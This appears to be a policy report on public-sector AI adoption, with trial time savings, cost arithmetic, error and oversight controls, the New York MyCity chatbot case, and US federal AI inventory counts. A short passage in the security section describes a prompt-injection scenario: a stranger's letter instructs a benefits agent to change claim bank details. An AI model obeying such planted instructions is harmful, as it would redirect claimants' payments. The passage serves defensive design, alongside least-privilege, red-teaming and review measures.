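The 26-minute daily saving is an average of rough answers. Respondents chose a range, and the Government Digital Service used the middle of each range, counting the highest range as 60 minutes. It calculated that the saving would total 13 working days a year. More than a third of users reported saving over half an hour a day, while 17% noticed no clear saving.

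People who gained little were probably less likely to answer the survey. About one in five licence holders had not used Copilot in the previous 30 days, but only 2% of survey respondents said they had not used it at all. If respondents estimated their time savings correctly and nobody else saved any time, the average saving across all 20,000 licences would be about 9 minutes a day.

The Department for Business and Trade tried harder to count the time that Copilot wasted. Users recorded how long each task took and how long it would have taken without the tool. If they did not use the output, or did the task only because they had Copilot, the evaluators counted the time as a loss, so 20 minutes spent generating an unneeded image counted as minus 20 minutes. Written work showed the largest savings, while scheduling meetings and generating images took longer with Copilot.

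The department found no evidence that these savings had made anyone more productive, and colleagues without licences had not noticed an improvement. This does not show that productivity stayed the same. Only six of those colleagues took part in the interviews, and a saving of a few minutes a day is hard for a colleague to notice. The evaluation did not assess value for money and recommended further work on it.

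The Department for Work and Pensions produced the strongest British evidence in January 2026, because it compared users with a large group of similar staff who had no licence and adjusted for differences in grade, job, age and enthusiasm for AI. It estimated that users saved 19 minutes a day. The comparison seems to have lowered the estimate considerably. In the same survey, 30% of users said they saved more than an hour a day, 33% said 30 to 60 minutes and 27% said less than 30 minutes. Averaging those answers by the Government Digital Service's method gives about 37 minutes, nearly twice the department's estimate.

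The 19-minute figure still has problems. Staff volunteered or were nominated by colleagues, nobody measured their work before the trial, and every figure is self-reported. The department describes the 19 minutes as a daily saving across eight routine tasks, but it estimates 26 minutes for searching alone, so 19 looks more like an average per task than a total. The trial also left out frontline staff such as those in Jobcentres, so it is weak evidence of how much time clerks in the benefits office's branches would save.

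All three British trials tested Copilot around the end of 2024, and AI models have improved greatly since. Some weaknesses that users reported then, such as poor handling of complex spreadsheets, may now be smaller or gone. But better models do not necessarily save officials more time. AiSeek's *71.7% of Gen-nai respondents satisfied* (2026), a news aggregator's summary from October, reports a survey on Gen-nai, the Japanese government's own AI service for its employees. Users saved an estimated 1.83 hours a week, or about 22 minutes a working day, and 31.2% of respondents used it rarely or never. The similar result could be a coincidence, since the tool, the work and the survey all differ from the British ones. It could also mean that habits and the supply of suitable work now limit the savings more than the technology does.

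### Turn the minutes into money

The value of a general assistant depends on the time it saves and on how much of that time people put to good use:

yearly value = minutes saved a day × working days ÷ 60 × hourly cost × share of time put to use

This example assumes 220 working days of 7.4 hours and an employee who costs £25 an hour, including pension and other employment costs. The licence costs £300 a year and one day of training uses £185 of working time, so the first year costs £485. These figures are round assumptions and don't come from the trials.

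If staff save the 26 minutes estimated by the Government Digital Service and put all of it to use, the gross value is 26 × 220 ÷ 60 × £25, or £2,383. Subtracting £485 leaves £1,898. The table repeats the calculation for the other estimates, including 9 minutes, which assumes that only survey respondents saved any time.

| Minutes saved a day | All the time put to use | Half put to use | A quarter put to use |
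|---|---|---|---|
| 26 | £1,898 | £707 | £111 |
| 19 | £1,257 | £386 | −£50 |
| 9 | £340 | −£73 | −£279 |

Each useful minute a day is worth about £92 a year, so the licence breaks even in the first year at 5.3 useful minutes a day. That is 20% of the time saved if the saving is 26 minutes, 28% if it is 19 and 59% if it is 9. In later years, without the training day, 3.3 minutes would be enough. If one licence in five goes unused, each active user needs about 6.6 useful minutes a day in the first year to cover the whole cost.

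The break-even point is low because software costs little compared with staff. It therefore does not matter much whether the true saving is 19 minutes or 26, but an office needs to know what people do with the time. At the Department for Work and Pensions, 89% of respondents said they used it for other work tasks. This suggests that staff put much of the time to use, but it does not show how much the extra work was worth.

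A finance ministry may ask the harder question of whether spending will fall. At 19 minutes saved per person in a 7.4-hour day, it takes about 23 employees to save the equivalent of one full-time post. If all 23 do the same job in one place, the office could leave one vacancy unfilled and save £40,700 a year, but no team could do without a person if they were spread across 23 teams. The £40,700 would pay for 84 first-year licences, so the assistant can cover its cost in cash even if most of the time saved never reduces the budget.

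A specialised system is different because most of its cost comes before it saves anything. Suppose the letter-sorting tool costs £200,000 to connect and £40,000 a year to run, and saves one minute on each of the 5,000 letters the office receives a week.

| | First year | Each later year |
|---|---|---|
| Value of time saved | £108,333 | £108,333 |
| Cost | £240,000 | £40,000 |
| Result | −£131,667 | £68,333 |

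The tool pays back the connection cost in just under three years, which many public bodies would consider a sound investment. It would still show a loss at the end of KPMG's 12 months, because later savings fall outside that period. To break even in the first year, the office would need about 11,000 letters a week. A pilot cannot prove the financial case by itself because it covers too few letters. One branch out of sixty handles about 83 letters a week, and the time saved on them is worth roughly £1,800 a year. The pilot can show whether the tool really saves one minute per letter, but the tool has to run in many branches before the savings cover its costs.

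### Why few governments can show a return

Only 10 of 36 OECD countries reported any study of the financial or other effects of a government AI use case, even a forecast. Four had measured the effect across a whole sector of government, and six across government as a whole. Yet half the countries told the OECD that they decide whether to adopt AI based on evidence of potential savings, so at least eight must have relied on such evidence without having studied any use case of their own. They may have used suppliers' figures or results from abroad, which may not apply to their own offices. These answers describe 2023 and 2024, before the British evaluations came out.

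Employees often adopt AI before their employer does, which makes returns harder to measure. *Is generative AI really changing public sector work?* (Esnaashari, Sippy and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 3,362 public employees in March 2025. In the seven European Union countries covered, 65% used generative AI, but only 19% said their organisation had adopted AI. An employer that did not introduce a tool has no start date for a before-and-after comparison, and may not know who uses it.

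In the same survey, 79% of generative AI users across all ten countries said it had made them more productive, but only 29% said it had increased what their employer expected of them. This suggests that some of the gains may not appear in the accounts. If a clerk finishes a report half an hour early and nobody assigns more work, the time may go into a better report, an easier day or another task. Esnaashari and colleagues recruited respondents through an online research panel and did not weight the results, so the percentages may not hold for public employees in general.

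Some benefits of an AI tool don't save money for the organisation that pays for it. If a benefits office answers claims a week sooner, the claimants gain but the office saves nothing. According to the OECD, Brazil's Alice system, which looks for fraud and errors in public purchasing, helped cut the time to process an audit from 400 days to 8. That result is easier to defend as days saved than as an estimated sum of money.

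In the global edition, 58% of respondents said traditional measures of return are not enough for AI, and KPMG recommends adding indirect and longer-term benefits. This would count faster decisions as a benefit, but it also makes it easier to find some measure on which any project succeeded. To guard against that, the office can choose two or three measures before launch, such as minutes per letter, days to a decision and the share of letters in the wrong tray, and record them for a month. It can then introduce the tool in stages, choosing the order at random, as it could with the training.

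Good evaluation also takes time. The Department for Work and Pensions published its results ten months after its trial ended. The Department for Business and Trade finished its Redbox trial in March 2025, but the evaluation came out in September 2026, after a new department had replaced Business and Trade. An organisation that answered KPMG's survey in 2025 could not have waited that long for proof and still met a 12-month forecast. Some organisations that now place themselves at the top adoption stage will therefore be relying on their own impression that several of their AI tools have produced returns.

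## Securing the system and catching its errors

The savings from an AI tool also depend on what its mistakes cost. Once the tool is in production, the office can no longer check it against the clerks' own sorting, so it needs other ways to catch its mistakes.

### What changes at scale

Suppose a tool gets 1% of cases wrong and makes a serious mistake in one of every 10,000, such as attaching a letter to a stranger's claim. The benefits office tries it on 500 letters, then uses it on all 260,000 that arrive in a year. A national tax authority uses a similar tool on 5 million.

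| | Pilot (500) | Benefits office (260,000) | Tax authority (5 million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary errors, 1 in 100 | 5 | 2,600 | 50,000 |
| Serious errors, 1 in 10,000 | Probably none | 26 | 500 |

At half an hour each, one clerk can correct five errors in a morning, but correcting all 50,000 would take 25,000 hours, or a year's work for about 15 people. The pilot would probably miss the serious errors. If one letter in 10,000 contains one, the chance of seeing at least one in 500 letters is 1 − 0.9999^500, or about 5%.

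A system that makes no errors in a pilot may still make many at scale. As a rule of thumb, if no errors occur in n cases, the true error rate could still be as high as 3 ÷ n, with 95% confidence. After 500 error-free cases, the rate could therefore be as high as 0.6%, which would mean 30,000 errors in 5 million cases.

A tool that is wrong 1% of the time may be better than clerks, but it can make the same mistake across sixty branches on the same day, whereas clerks' mistakes differ from branch to branch.

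A wider roll-out also gives attackers more chances. If one employee in 1,000 gives away a password each year, a pilot with ten clerks would have a leak about once a century. With 3,000 clerks, the office should expect three leaks a year, and each could expose live claims instead of a batch of old scans.

AI agents add another risk because they read letters from strangers and can change official records. Someone could send a letter with a sentence telling the agent to replace the bank details on a claim, and a badly protected agent might follow it as if it came from the government office.

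### KPMG's security figures

In the government edition, 38% of respondents, or about 44 people, called their cybersecurity mature. This is the highest of five levels in KPMG's survey and means that the organisation continuously improves its processes, so some of the other 62% may still have sound security. But 55 respondents expected their organisations to reach the top adoption stage within a year, and at least 11 of them did not yet claim mature cybersecurity.

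About 74 respondents (64%) planned to spend more on cybersecurity over the coming year. Security and data protection also topped their concerns about collaboration.

The government edition overstates how many organisations have "fully scaled" cybersecurity technologies. Its text gives 47% today and 77% expected within a year, but KPMG's own chart gives 21% and 51%. The larger figures include a further 26% in each case whose strategy is funded and on track but not yet fully scaled. The expected rise is 30 points either way, but the text more than doubles the current figure.

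### Classify the use by its possible harm

The office should first decide how much harm each tool could do, because checking every tool as strictly as the riskiest one would waste time. The US Office of Management and Budget (OMB) provides a useful test in M-25-21, its April 2025 memorandum on AI in federal agencies. OMB defines AI as "high-impact" if its output is a principal basis for decisions that significantly affect things such as people's rights, safety or access to services. It presumes that AI is high-impact when used as a principal basis for deciding whether someone stays eligible for a benefit.

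By this test, an agent that changes addresses and recalculates payments is high-impact. The letter-sorting tool probably isn't, although the office should take extra care with medical certificates, since losing one can delay a payment. The agent can still be high-impact if a clerk approves its work, because OMB's definition can apply with or without human oversight.

### Assess it, then test it on real cases

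An impact assessment sets out what a tool is for, what data it uses, whom it could harm and what it costs. OMB requires agencies to complete one before deploying high-impact AI. A reviewer who did not help develop the tool must comment on the assessment, and the official who accepts the risk must sign it. According to the OECD, Canadian federal departments must complete a similar assessment before deploying an automated decision system, and they publish the results.

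Tests should include difficult cases as well as typical ones. A random sample of 500 letters might contain only two or three about a death or a court order, so the office should add more of these. To have a 95% chance of seeing an error that occurs once in 1,000 cases, it needs to test about 3,000 cases.

An agency that buys a tool may not be able to inspect the model, but OMB allows it to test the tool by sending queries and examining the answers. Staff should ask the same question several times and in different words. Some should also try to make the tool fail (red-teaming).

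### Limit what it can reach

Access limits reduce the damage from errors and attacks that testing misses. Rudolf Rojas, an IT security lead at the US Department of Agriculture, wants AI agents to have "minimal privileges, minimal role", as Will (2026) reports in *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts*. He would let them run without a human in the loop only if the agency had a strong risk management framework and had analysed its networks.

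The benefits office could give its agent a separate account that can open one claim at a time and edit the address but not the bank details. If the agent normally makes 200 changes a day, the system could lock the account after 300. A malicious letter might still get the agent to enter a wrong address, but it could not redirect a payment to another bank account.

### Decide what people will review

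Rojas considers it "untenable" to keep a human in the loop for AI tasks, because cuts have left his department without the staff and contract support to do so. Ajay Phogat, an adviser at US Customs and Border Protection, favours human involvement. He compared using AI to giving a child a gun, where the person who hands it over remains responsible.

The staff time needed for review depends on which cases people check. If the agent handles 1,000 changes of address a week and a clerk needs five minutes to check each, full review takes 83 hours a week, the work of more than two full-time clerks. If 150 of the changes would lower somebody's payment, checking only those takes 12.5 hours and covers many of the cases in which an error would hurt a claimant most.

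The office could also check a random 50 of the remaining 850 each week. At a 1% error rate, the 850 would contain eight or nine errors a week, and clerks would find about one every two weeks. Sampling can therefore measure the error rate, but it leaves most of the errors in place.

Reviewers may also stop checking a tool's output closely when it is nearly always right. A manager can test for this by adding a few known errors to the queue and seeing whether the reviewers catch them.

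### Offer an appeal

OMB requires agencies to offer people affected by AI-enabled decisions a timely human review and, when appropriate, a chance to appeal. An agency can adapt its existing appeals process. Claimants also need to know what to challenge, so the office's letter should explain what changed, which facts the agent used and how to reach a person. The office should have to show that its figures are right. Under Australia's Robodebt scheme, recipients were left to disprove the government's figures.

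The number of appeals is a poor measure of the number of errors. Someone whose letter went to the wrong tray may not know about the mistake, and few people appeal when they are overpaid.

### Monitor it and be ready to stop

A tool can become less accurate after launch because the supplier updates the model or the incoming letters change. The office can detect this by continuing to check its random sample of about 200 cases a month. It might decide in advance to suspend the agent if a month's sample contains seven or more errors. If the agent's error rate were still the expected 1%, that many errors would occur by chance in fewer than one month in 100.

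Suspending a tool is practical only if staff can do the work without it. If an office no longer has enough clerks who can process changes of address, managers will be tempted to keep a faulty agent running. They can test whether staff can cope without the agent by switching it off in one branch for a day.

### How many governments require these checks

All 36 OECD countries surveyed had at least one guardrail, meaning a rule or check that limits how government may use AI. Specific controls were much less common:

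| Control | OECD countries (of 36) |
|---|---|
| Required risk assessment before deployment | 14 |
| Internal review committees | 12 |
| Audits after deployment | 11 |
| Law or standard on algorithmic transparency | 11 |
| Citizen feedback or complaint mechanisms | 8 |
| Open register of algorithms | 6 |

These figures cover 2023 and 2024, and some governments have acted since. In late 2025, for example, Australia introduced mandatory impact assessments for certain uses. A public body can also do more than its national rules require.

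Having a control does not guarantee that it works. The OECD points out that a review committee's effect depends on whether it can make or enforce decisions, and that poorly designed audits can create false confidence. Algorithm registers vary in size, from more than 1,300 algorithms in the Netherlands to 131 records in the United Kingdom.

Rules for generative AI are especially weak on what happens after a mistake. Of the 36 countries, 27 had ethical guidelines for using it, but only seven had an accountability framework for misuse or errors.

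### The American rules in late 2026

OMB gave federal agencies until 3 April 2026 to apply its minimum practices to high-impact AI or stop using it. Besides the checks described above, agencies must train the people who operate the AI and, where appropriate, let users and the public give feedback.

Pilots are exempt from the full requirements if they are limited in scale and duration, the agency's chief AI officer has certified them, and staff follow the required practices where feasible. An agency may therefore first face the full requirements when it expands a successful pilot. The chief AI officer can also waive a practice if following it would increase overall risk or unacceptably impede critical operations.

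FedScoop's *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready* reports that the Department of Veterans Affairs completed the compliance entries for 90 high-impact uses and retired or rolled back four others. NASA said its only high-impact use had proper guardrails, but its inventory showed that an independent review was still missing. The departments of Justice and Homeland Security were among the agencies that had not posted updated inventories.

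Agencies can also avoid the duties by changing a tool's classification. The Department of Energy moved two Microsoft Copilot products at a national laboratory out of the high-impact category. The change may be correct, since many people use such assistants for routine writing, but the agency was classifying its own tools.

The boundary of the high-impact category was still unsettled in the autumn. The Small Business Administration had identified no high-impact uses of AI, and its inspector general called for better classification, according to FedScoop's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The Office of Personnel Management had advised that AI supporting the evaluation of job applicants probably falls outside the category, according to FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026). OMB presumes that AI is high-impact if it serves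 as a principal basis for pre-employment screening, so whether a hiring tool qualifies depends on how much recruiters rely on it.

In October, Levinson-Waldman and Stafford (2026) argued in *DHS’s AI Inventory Reveals the Limits of Federal AI Transparency Law* that the Department of Homeland Security had not met even minimal transparency standards. The American rules are binding, but an agency can fail to meet them and keep operating. In the European Union, the AI Act's duties for high-risk systems have been postponed until December 2027 and August 2028.

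### New York's business chatbot

New York City's MyCity chatbot is an example of a tool that a government released widely while still calling it a test. The city launched it in autumn 2023 as a pilot that would give business owners "trusted information" from more than 2,000 web pages (New York City, 2023).

Journalists from The Markup and THE CITY tested the chatbot with questions about city rules. It told them that businesses could take workers' tips and refuse cash, both of which are illegal, and that landlords could discriminate against tenants with housing vouchers, which is illegal except in rare circumstances.

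The journalists published their findings on 29 March 2024. Mayor Eric Adams promised to fix the problems. The city left the chatbot online and told users more prominently not to treat its answers as legal or professional advice, which is little help to a shopkeeper who is asking because she doesn't know the rule. When the reporters asked the chatbot whether they could use it for professional business advice, it answered yes, according to The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active Despite Widespread Evidence* (2024). Julia Stoyanovich, a professor at New York University, called the city's approach "reckless and irresponsible", according to NYU's *NYC’s AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

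The city later improved some answers, and in March 2025 it extended the chatbot to general questions about government services. But the New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) found that the chatbot was still inconsistent. When asked about business trash disposal, it first said it had no information, then gave a detailed answer to the same question. It answered a question about summer camps for a "5 year old kid" but not for a "kid 5 year old". The auditors warned that such problems could particularly affect people who speak English as a second language.

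The city's technology office claimed an accuracy rate of more than 95%. The auditors found that the office had calculated this rate from the number of prompts it had recorded. Based on the number of questions people had asked, the rate for August 2025 ranged from 84.8% to 92.7%.

The auditors and the city also disagreed about user ratings. People asked more than 2,200 questions in July and August 2025, and 70 people left ratings, 50 of which were negative. The auditors reported that 71% of them were dissatisfied, while the city divided negative ratings by all responses and got around 2.25%. Neither figure is an error rate, because annoyed users may be more likely to leave a rating, and users who believed a wrong answer had no reason to complain. The city could have estimated the error rate by asking experts to grade a random sample of answers.

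The auditors recommended red-teaming. The technology office replied that it already did this, but gave them only a one-page summary of a 2023 test.

Adams's successor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" in January 2026 and put its cost at around half a million dollars. The city had taken it down by 4 February, according to The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026). This was 22 months after the journalists published the errors, and the chatbot was still officially in beta testing. The city's lawyers would probably have found the problem before launch by asking the chatbot a few dozen questions, and the city could have taken it offline much sooner if it had agreed in advance on a rule for doing so.

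A New York City law passed in 2025 requires a new Office of Algorithmic Accountability to assess agencies' tools and handle public complaints. The office was due by June 2026, but in July there was no sign that it existed, according to City & State's *Mamdani’s government has started to embrace AI. Will he?* (2026).

### Whether checks slow useful adoption

Greg Barbaccia, the US federal chief information officer, attributed the widening gap in federal AI adoption largely to "unnecessary bureaucracy" and outdated procurement (White House, 2025). Jennifer Pahlka, founder of Code for America, argues that laws lose their intended flexibility as they pass down a hierarchy. For example, a sensible requirement to assess risky systems could become a sixty-page form for a letter-sorting tool. The OECD, which quotes Pahlka, suggests that clear central guidance can help by sparing each team from having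 to interpret the rules itself.

Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology, an American advocacy group, told FedScoop that without such checks agencies cannot confirm that their riskiest tools work. He noted that the Trump administration had kept many of the Biden administration's risk practices. Barbaccia was praising the policy that includes those practices, so the two may disagree more about the paperwork than about the checks themselves.

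The OECD's country data give some support to the view that governments can combine checks on AI with wide use of it. Six countries have both a transparency standard and an open register of algorithms, and three of them (Estonia, France and Korea) use AI in all four areas of government that the OECD measures. Only four of the other 30 countries do. The numbers are small, and capable administrations may be better at both, but strict transparency has not prevented wide use in those three countries.

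How long checks take depends on the tool. The benefits office could test its letter-sorting tool on 3,000 old letters in a few weeks. An agent that changes payments also needs an independent assessment, an appeals process and enough trained reviewers. An organisation that planned several such agents in 2025 would probably have had to choose between proper checks and KPMG's 12-month deadline.

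## Whether governments reached scale in 2026

Official counts show that many governments use AI, but none of the counts below measures how many public bodies have reached KPMG's top adoption stage. Some count countries and others count use cases, and the most recent covers the start of 2026. Comparing them with the 48% requires a more precise definition of "at scale" than KPMG gave its respondents.

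### A test of scale

An AI system is at scale if it meets four conditions:

| Condition | Evidence | How the letter-sorting tool could fail |
|---|---|---|
| It is in production | Staff rely on it for their daily work | Clerks still sort the same letters by hand |
| It reaches a stated share of eligible staff or cases | The number of users or cases, divided by the number it is meant to cover | Only one branch of sixty uses it, so it sorts less than 2% of the post |
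| It has a measured return | A comparison with the work before the tool, after subtracting costs | The office knows how many letters the tool sorts, but not whether this saves time |
| It has funding beyond its trial | A place in the regular budget | The supplier's free period ends in March and nobody has agreed to pay |

The organisation has to choose the share in the second condition, preferably before launch. For letter sorting, 80% of the post might be reasonable. The organisation also has to define "eligible". If the tool can read only typed letters, which make up 70% of the post, and sorts 95% of them, it handles about 67% of all letters. The office could truthfully report either percentage.

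The fourth condition excludes demonstrations that an organisation could not afford to continue. Vuppala, Roberts and colleagues describe a "free-pilot trap" in *How can the public sector meet the AI moment?*, a series from the consultancy McKinsey. A supplier offers a cheap or free trial that impresses everyone, but the agency then has to rebuild almost all of it for wider use.

KPMG's top stage requires returns from several use cases, which this test does not. But unlike the test, it sets no threshold for use and does not require measured returns or permanent funding. An organisation with several systems that pass the test clearly belongs at the top stage, but one that chose that stage in the survey might have no system that passes.

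### Countries and projects in official counts

Between the OECD's 2023 and 2025 surveys, the share of countries using AI in their internal processes rose from 70% (23 of 33) to 86% (31 of 36). The share using it in public services rose from 67% (22 of 33) to 75% (27 of 36). The share using it in policymaking changed little, from 33% to 36%.

Greece, the Slovak Republic and Switzerland were missing in 2023 but joined the later survey, so part of the rise could come from them. Even if all three use AI internally, the number doing so among the original 33 countries must have grown from 23 to at least 28, which is a clear increase. For public services, the same calculation gives a rise from 22 to at least 24, so the growth could be as small as two countries.

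These figures show that governments use AI, which is only part of the first condition. The OECD also found that 64% of countries used generative AI for at least one purpose, most often to help public servants with tasks such as drafting and searching. It found that this use was concentrated in lower-risk tasks and was much less common in high-stakes operations.

The European Commission counts individual projects, which gives a better idea of how far they have progressed. Its Public Sector Tech Watch had data on nearly 1,500 AI use cases in 2024, according to the OECD. Of these, 58% were planned, in development or in pilots, so at most 42%, or about 630, were in full use. The share in use rose in the latest rounds of data collection, but the data do not show whether any project spread beyond the office that first used it.

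In a database of public-sector AI in Latin America and the Caribbean, 70% of projects are in use, a much higher share than in the European data. This does not necessarily mean that Latin American governments are further ahead. The database draws on public information, and governments are more likely to publicise a working service than a plan. Much of the European data came from governments themselves, which can also report projects they have not publicised.

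The OECD's own collection is skewed in the same way as the Latin American one. Most of the cases it covers had moved beyond small pilots, partly because the OECD tended to choose cases with more public information. Most of those in use had not spread beyond their original offices or processes. That is not necessarily a failure. A tool for checking customs forms may have no use elsewhere, but it could still be at scale by the test above if it handled most of the forms it was built for.

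The OECD has worked on government AI since 2019 and had expected to find more projects in full use. Most of the projects used older, better-understood kinds of AI, so new technology does not explain the shortfall. One possible explanation is that some older systems have become so ordinary that officials no longer report them as AI. If so, project counts understate how much AI governments have in production.

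### The American inventory

The United States did not take part in the OECD survey, but it publishes the most detailed count of projects. Federal agencies must list their AI use cases every year, and OMB combines the lists. Agencies had to post their 2025 lists by 28 January 2026, and OMB published the combined list on 14 April.

AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, a public register rebuilt from OMB's file, gives the number at each stage:

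| Stage | Use cases | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-deployment | 1,479 | 41% |
| Pilot | 440 | 12% |
| Deployed | 1,040 | 29% |
| Retired | 314 | 9% |
| None of these four | 338 | 9% |
| Total | 3,611 | 100% |

More than half of the use cases were still in development or pilots. Even if all 338 in the last row were in operation, the deployed share would be only 38%. Global Government Forum's *Number of AI use cases in the US federal government* (2026) reports that 1,818 use cases "have been deployed or piloted". That figure is the sum of the pilots, the deployed cases and the 338, so it doesn't show how many are in production.

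OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2026) defines a use case as operational if an agency is actively authorising or using it to support its work. This roughly matches the test's first condition, although a system that staff are allowed to use but rarely do could also qualify. The definition does not require a minimum number of users, a measured return or permanent funding, so the 29% is closer to an upper limit on the share at scale than to an estimate of it.

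Agencies also differ widely from the average. The Department of Justice listed 188 of its 315 entries (60%) as active, according to MeriTalk's *DOJ says AI use cases grew nearly 31% in 2025*, and about 62% of those in use were for law enforcement. NASA told FedScoop that most of its systems were still in research. Leaving out NASA's 425 entries would raise the federal share only from 29% to 33%, even if none of them were deployed.

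*Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026), from the Washington research institute Brookings, found that large agencies reported an average of 211 AI use cases, midsize agencies 48 and small ones five. KPMG surveyed only large organisations, so its respondents probably had more AI projects than a typical public body.

### How fast federal use is growing

FedScoop's *Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB* and Brookings put the inventory's growth at about 70%, while Global Government Forum puts it at about 105%. All three use the same total for 2025, but the higher rate starts from 1,757 use cases in 2024, while the lower rate implies about 2,130.

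Some of the growth came from changes in reporting. NASA went from 18 entries to 425, which accounts for more than a quarter of the increase when measured against the larger 2024 total. A NASA spokeswoman told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI had not changed much, and that it was now listing research projects it had previously left out.

A longer comparison gives stronger evidence of growth. Agencies reported about 200 AI uses in operation in the 2022 fiscal year, according to the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the federal government for Congress. The 2025 inventory lists about five times as many. Changes in reporting also account for some of that rise, but they are unlikely to explain a fivefold increase.

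Agencies also retire AI projects. They must list a use case as retired if it appeared in the previous year's inventory and they have since stopped developing or using it. They retired about 15% of the projects they had listed in 2024. FedScoop gives a lower figure, 9%, because it divides by the 2025 total, which includes new projects that could not yet be listed as retired. Some of the retired projects had probably served their purpose or been replaced by something better. Even so, a forecast that counts only the projects advancing to later stages will be too high.

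The budget calendar slows the move from pilot to permanent service. According to Brookings, US federal budgeting begins a year and a half before the fiscal year. Work on the budget for the year starting in October 2026 would have begun around April 2025. An agency whose pilot succeeded in summer 2025 may have had to wait until October 2027 for regular funding, after KPMG's 12 months had ended. To get money sooner, it could move funds from another project or apply to the Technology Modernization Fund, which has supported more than 60 projects at 34 agencies.

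Agencies also seem to need outside help to bring projects into full use. Among projects not yet deployed, in-house development and contracting are about equally common, but contractors were involved in 72% of those in full use. Brookings suggests that agencies may be able to build prototypes but not finished services, or that newer projects may rely more on in-house staff because agencies now have more such staff. Most inventory entries omit who developed the project, so the inventory can't show which explanation is right.

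### Chatbots for whole departments

In the US, the clearest evidence of wide deployment is for general chatbots. Eric Ueland, OMB's deputy director for management, said in April 2026 that more than three-quarters of the large agencies covered by the Chief Financial Officers Act had reported deploying at least one major chatbot, such as ChatGPT, Copilot or Gemini, to at least 10,000 employees in 2025.

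Ten thousand employees would be two-thirds of an agency with 15,000 staff but 5% of one with 200,000. The figure also counts everyone who had access, which may include people who seldom used it. In Japan, 31% of respondents to a survey on the government's own AI service rarely or never used it. If the same share applied at an American agency, about 6,900 of 10,000 account holders would be regular or occasional users.

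Licence counts would help, and some officials already publish them. The Department of Energy's *DOE AI Use Case Inventory* includes a spreadsheet with estimated licence numbers for each category of use. If every agency published licence counts along with the numbers of eligible employees and monthly users, readers could check the second condition directly.

An agency may record a chatbot roll-out as one line in its inventory or put it in a separate list. In 2025, some agencies listed commercial AI products separately from their main inventories for the first time. The federal total could therefore include a project that helps five scientists but omit a chatbot for 10,000 employees.

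The total also leaves out the Department of Defense, which had 378 AI use cases as of February 2026, according to GAO's *Artificial Intelligence*, published in October 2026. Other agencies have reported late. The Small Business Administration had used AI since at least 2021 but did not post an inventory until spring 2026, according to FedScoop.

### What auditors found

GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2025) examined the 2024 inventories of 11 US agencies and found that generative AI use cases had risen from 32 to 282 in a year. Agencies had only written down a need and some requirements for 84 of the 282 (30%), and were buying or developing another 75 (27%). The remaining 123 (44%) were in testing, in operation or retired. The share in operation was therefore at most 44%, and probably lower, since a group that large is likely to include some in testing or retired.

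GAO considered these inventories reliable enough for an overview of the number and types of projects, but it did not test whether each system worked or saved money. The figures are also nearly two years old, and many of the projects may have gone into production since.

In Britain, Parliament's Public Accounts Committee found "few examples of successful at-scale adoption across government" in 2025, according to the OECD, which considers the UK one of the more advanced governments in its use of AI. The Copilot trial at the end of 2024 was large, but its 20,000 licences covered less than 4% of a civil service of more than half a million people, and they were for a three-month experiment. The trial put the tool into daily use and produced an estimate of its benefits, but by itself it did not meet the fourth condition, or the second for the civil service as a whole.

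The committee also found that the government had no systematic way to collect lessons from its pilots. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence Acquisitions* (2026) reported a similar problem in the United States. Four agencies, including the departments of Defense and Veterans Affairs, were not systematically collecting lessons from their AI purchases because their policies did not require it. All four agreed to change this. Until they do, a team that discovers a bad contract term or a useful test has no reliable way to tell the next team, and later projects may repeat the same mistakes.

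### Three systems in wide use

The OECD gives three examples that look much closer to scale than the average project: Brazil's Alice; Korea's e-RFP Assistance System, a tool for drafting requests for proposals; and Iceland's Askur, a chatbot that answers questions on the government's central website.

| System | Reported use and results | What the published figures leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Analysed nearly 191,000 purchases in 2023 and triggered 203 audits; time to process an audit fell from 400 days to 8 | The share of all purchases it covers, and the money saved |
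| e-RFP | Cut preparation time by 70%; 99.9% of documents comply with purchasing rules | The number of documents or users, and the compliance rate before |
| Askur | Handles 90% of citizens' correspondence and has significantly reduced calls and emails | The share of answers that were correct, and the size of the reduction |

The OECD reports all these figures but does not name an independent evaluator for any of them. They probably come from the governments that run the systems.

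Alice has the strongest evidence of a return. The 203 audits examined contracts worth €4.15 billion, but that figure does not measure savings. About one purchase in 940 led to an audit. To work out the financial return, Brazil's government would have to know how many of those audits found a real problem and how much loss they prevented.

Askur has the clearest figure for reach, and 90% would meet almost any threshold. However, "addressing" a message is easier than resolving it. If someone asks how to renew a passport, gets an unhelpful answer and phones the office, the chatbot has still addressed the question. The fall in calls suggests this does not happen too often, but the OECD does not say how often.

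The Korean figures show a large time saving per document, but the total saving is unclear without the number of officials who use the system. It could be ten hours a month or ten thousand. The 99.9% compliance rate is impressive only if officials often broke the rules when writing the documents themselves.

All three systems appear to be in production, and each meets at least one other condition fairly well. None meets every condition on the published figures, mainly because important numbers are missing. The OECD does not describe their budgets, though a system that a country routinely uses for purchasing or correspondence probably has continuing funds. All three were running before KPMG's forecast period began, so they show that scale is possible in government, but not that more organisations reached it in 2026.

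### Other surveys of public bodies

McKinsey scores organisations on an "AI quotient" from 0 to 100. Vuppala and colleagues put the public sector at 26, nine points below the global average of 35. Open Magazine's *Governments Must Move Beyond AI Pilots to Unlock Full Potential* puts it at 28, five points below an average of 33. The figures may differ because McKinsey revised its page after journalists saw it.

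The score measures maturity, so 26 does not mean that 26% of public bodies use AI at scale. The average could be 26 if every organisation scored 26, or if a quarter scored 100 and most of the rest scored close to zero. The score supports KPMG's finding that government started behind other sectors, but it cannot confirm or refute the 48%.

McKinsey also reports that about 70% of AI programmes organised around a whole process reach production, compared with 30% of those led by individual use cases. In the benefits office, a whole-process programme would redesign everything from the arrival of a claim to the first payment, rather than just add a sorting tool. More capable organisations may be the ones that attempt whole processes, which could explain some of the difference. McKinsey also sells this kind of redesign, and reaching production is only the first condition of scale.

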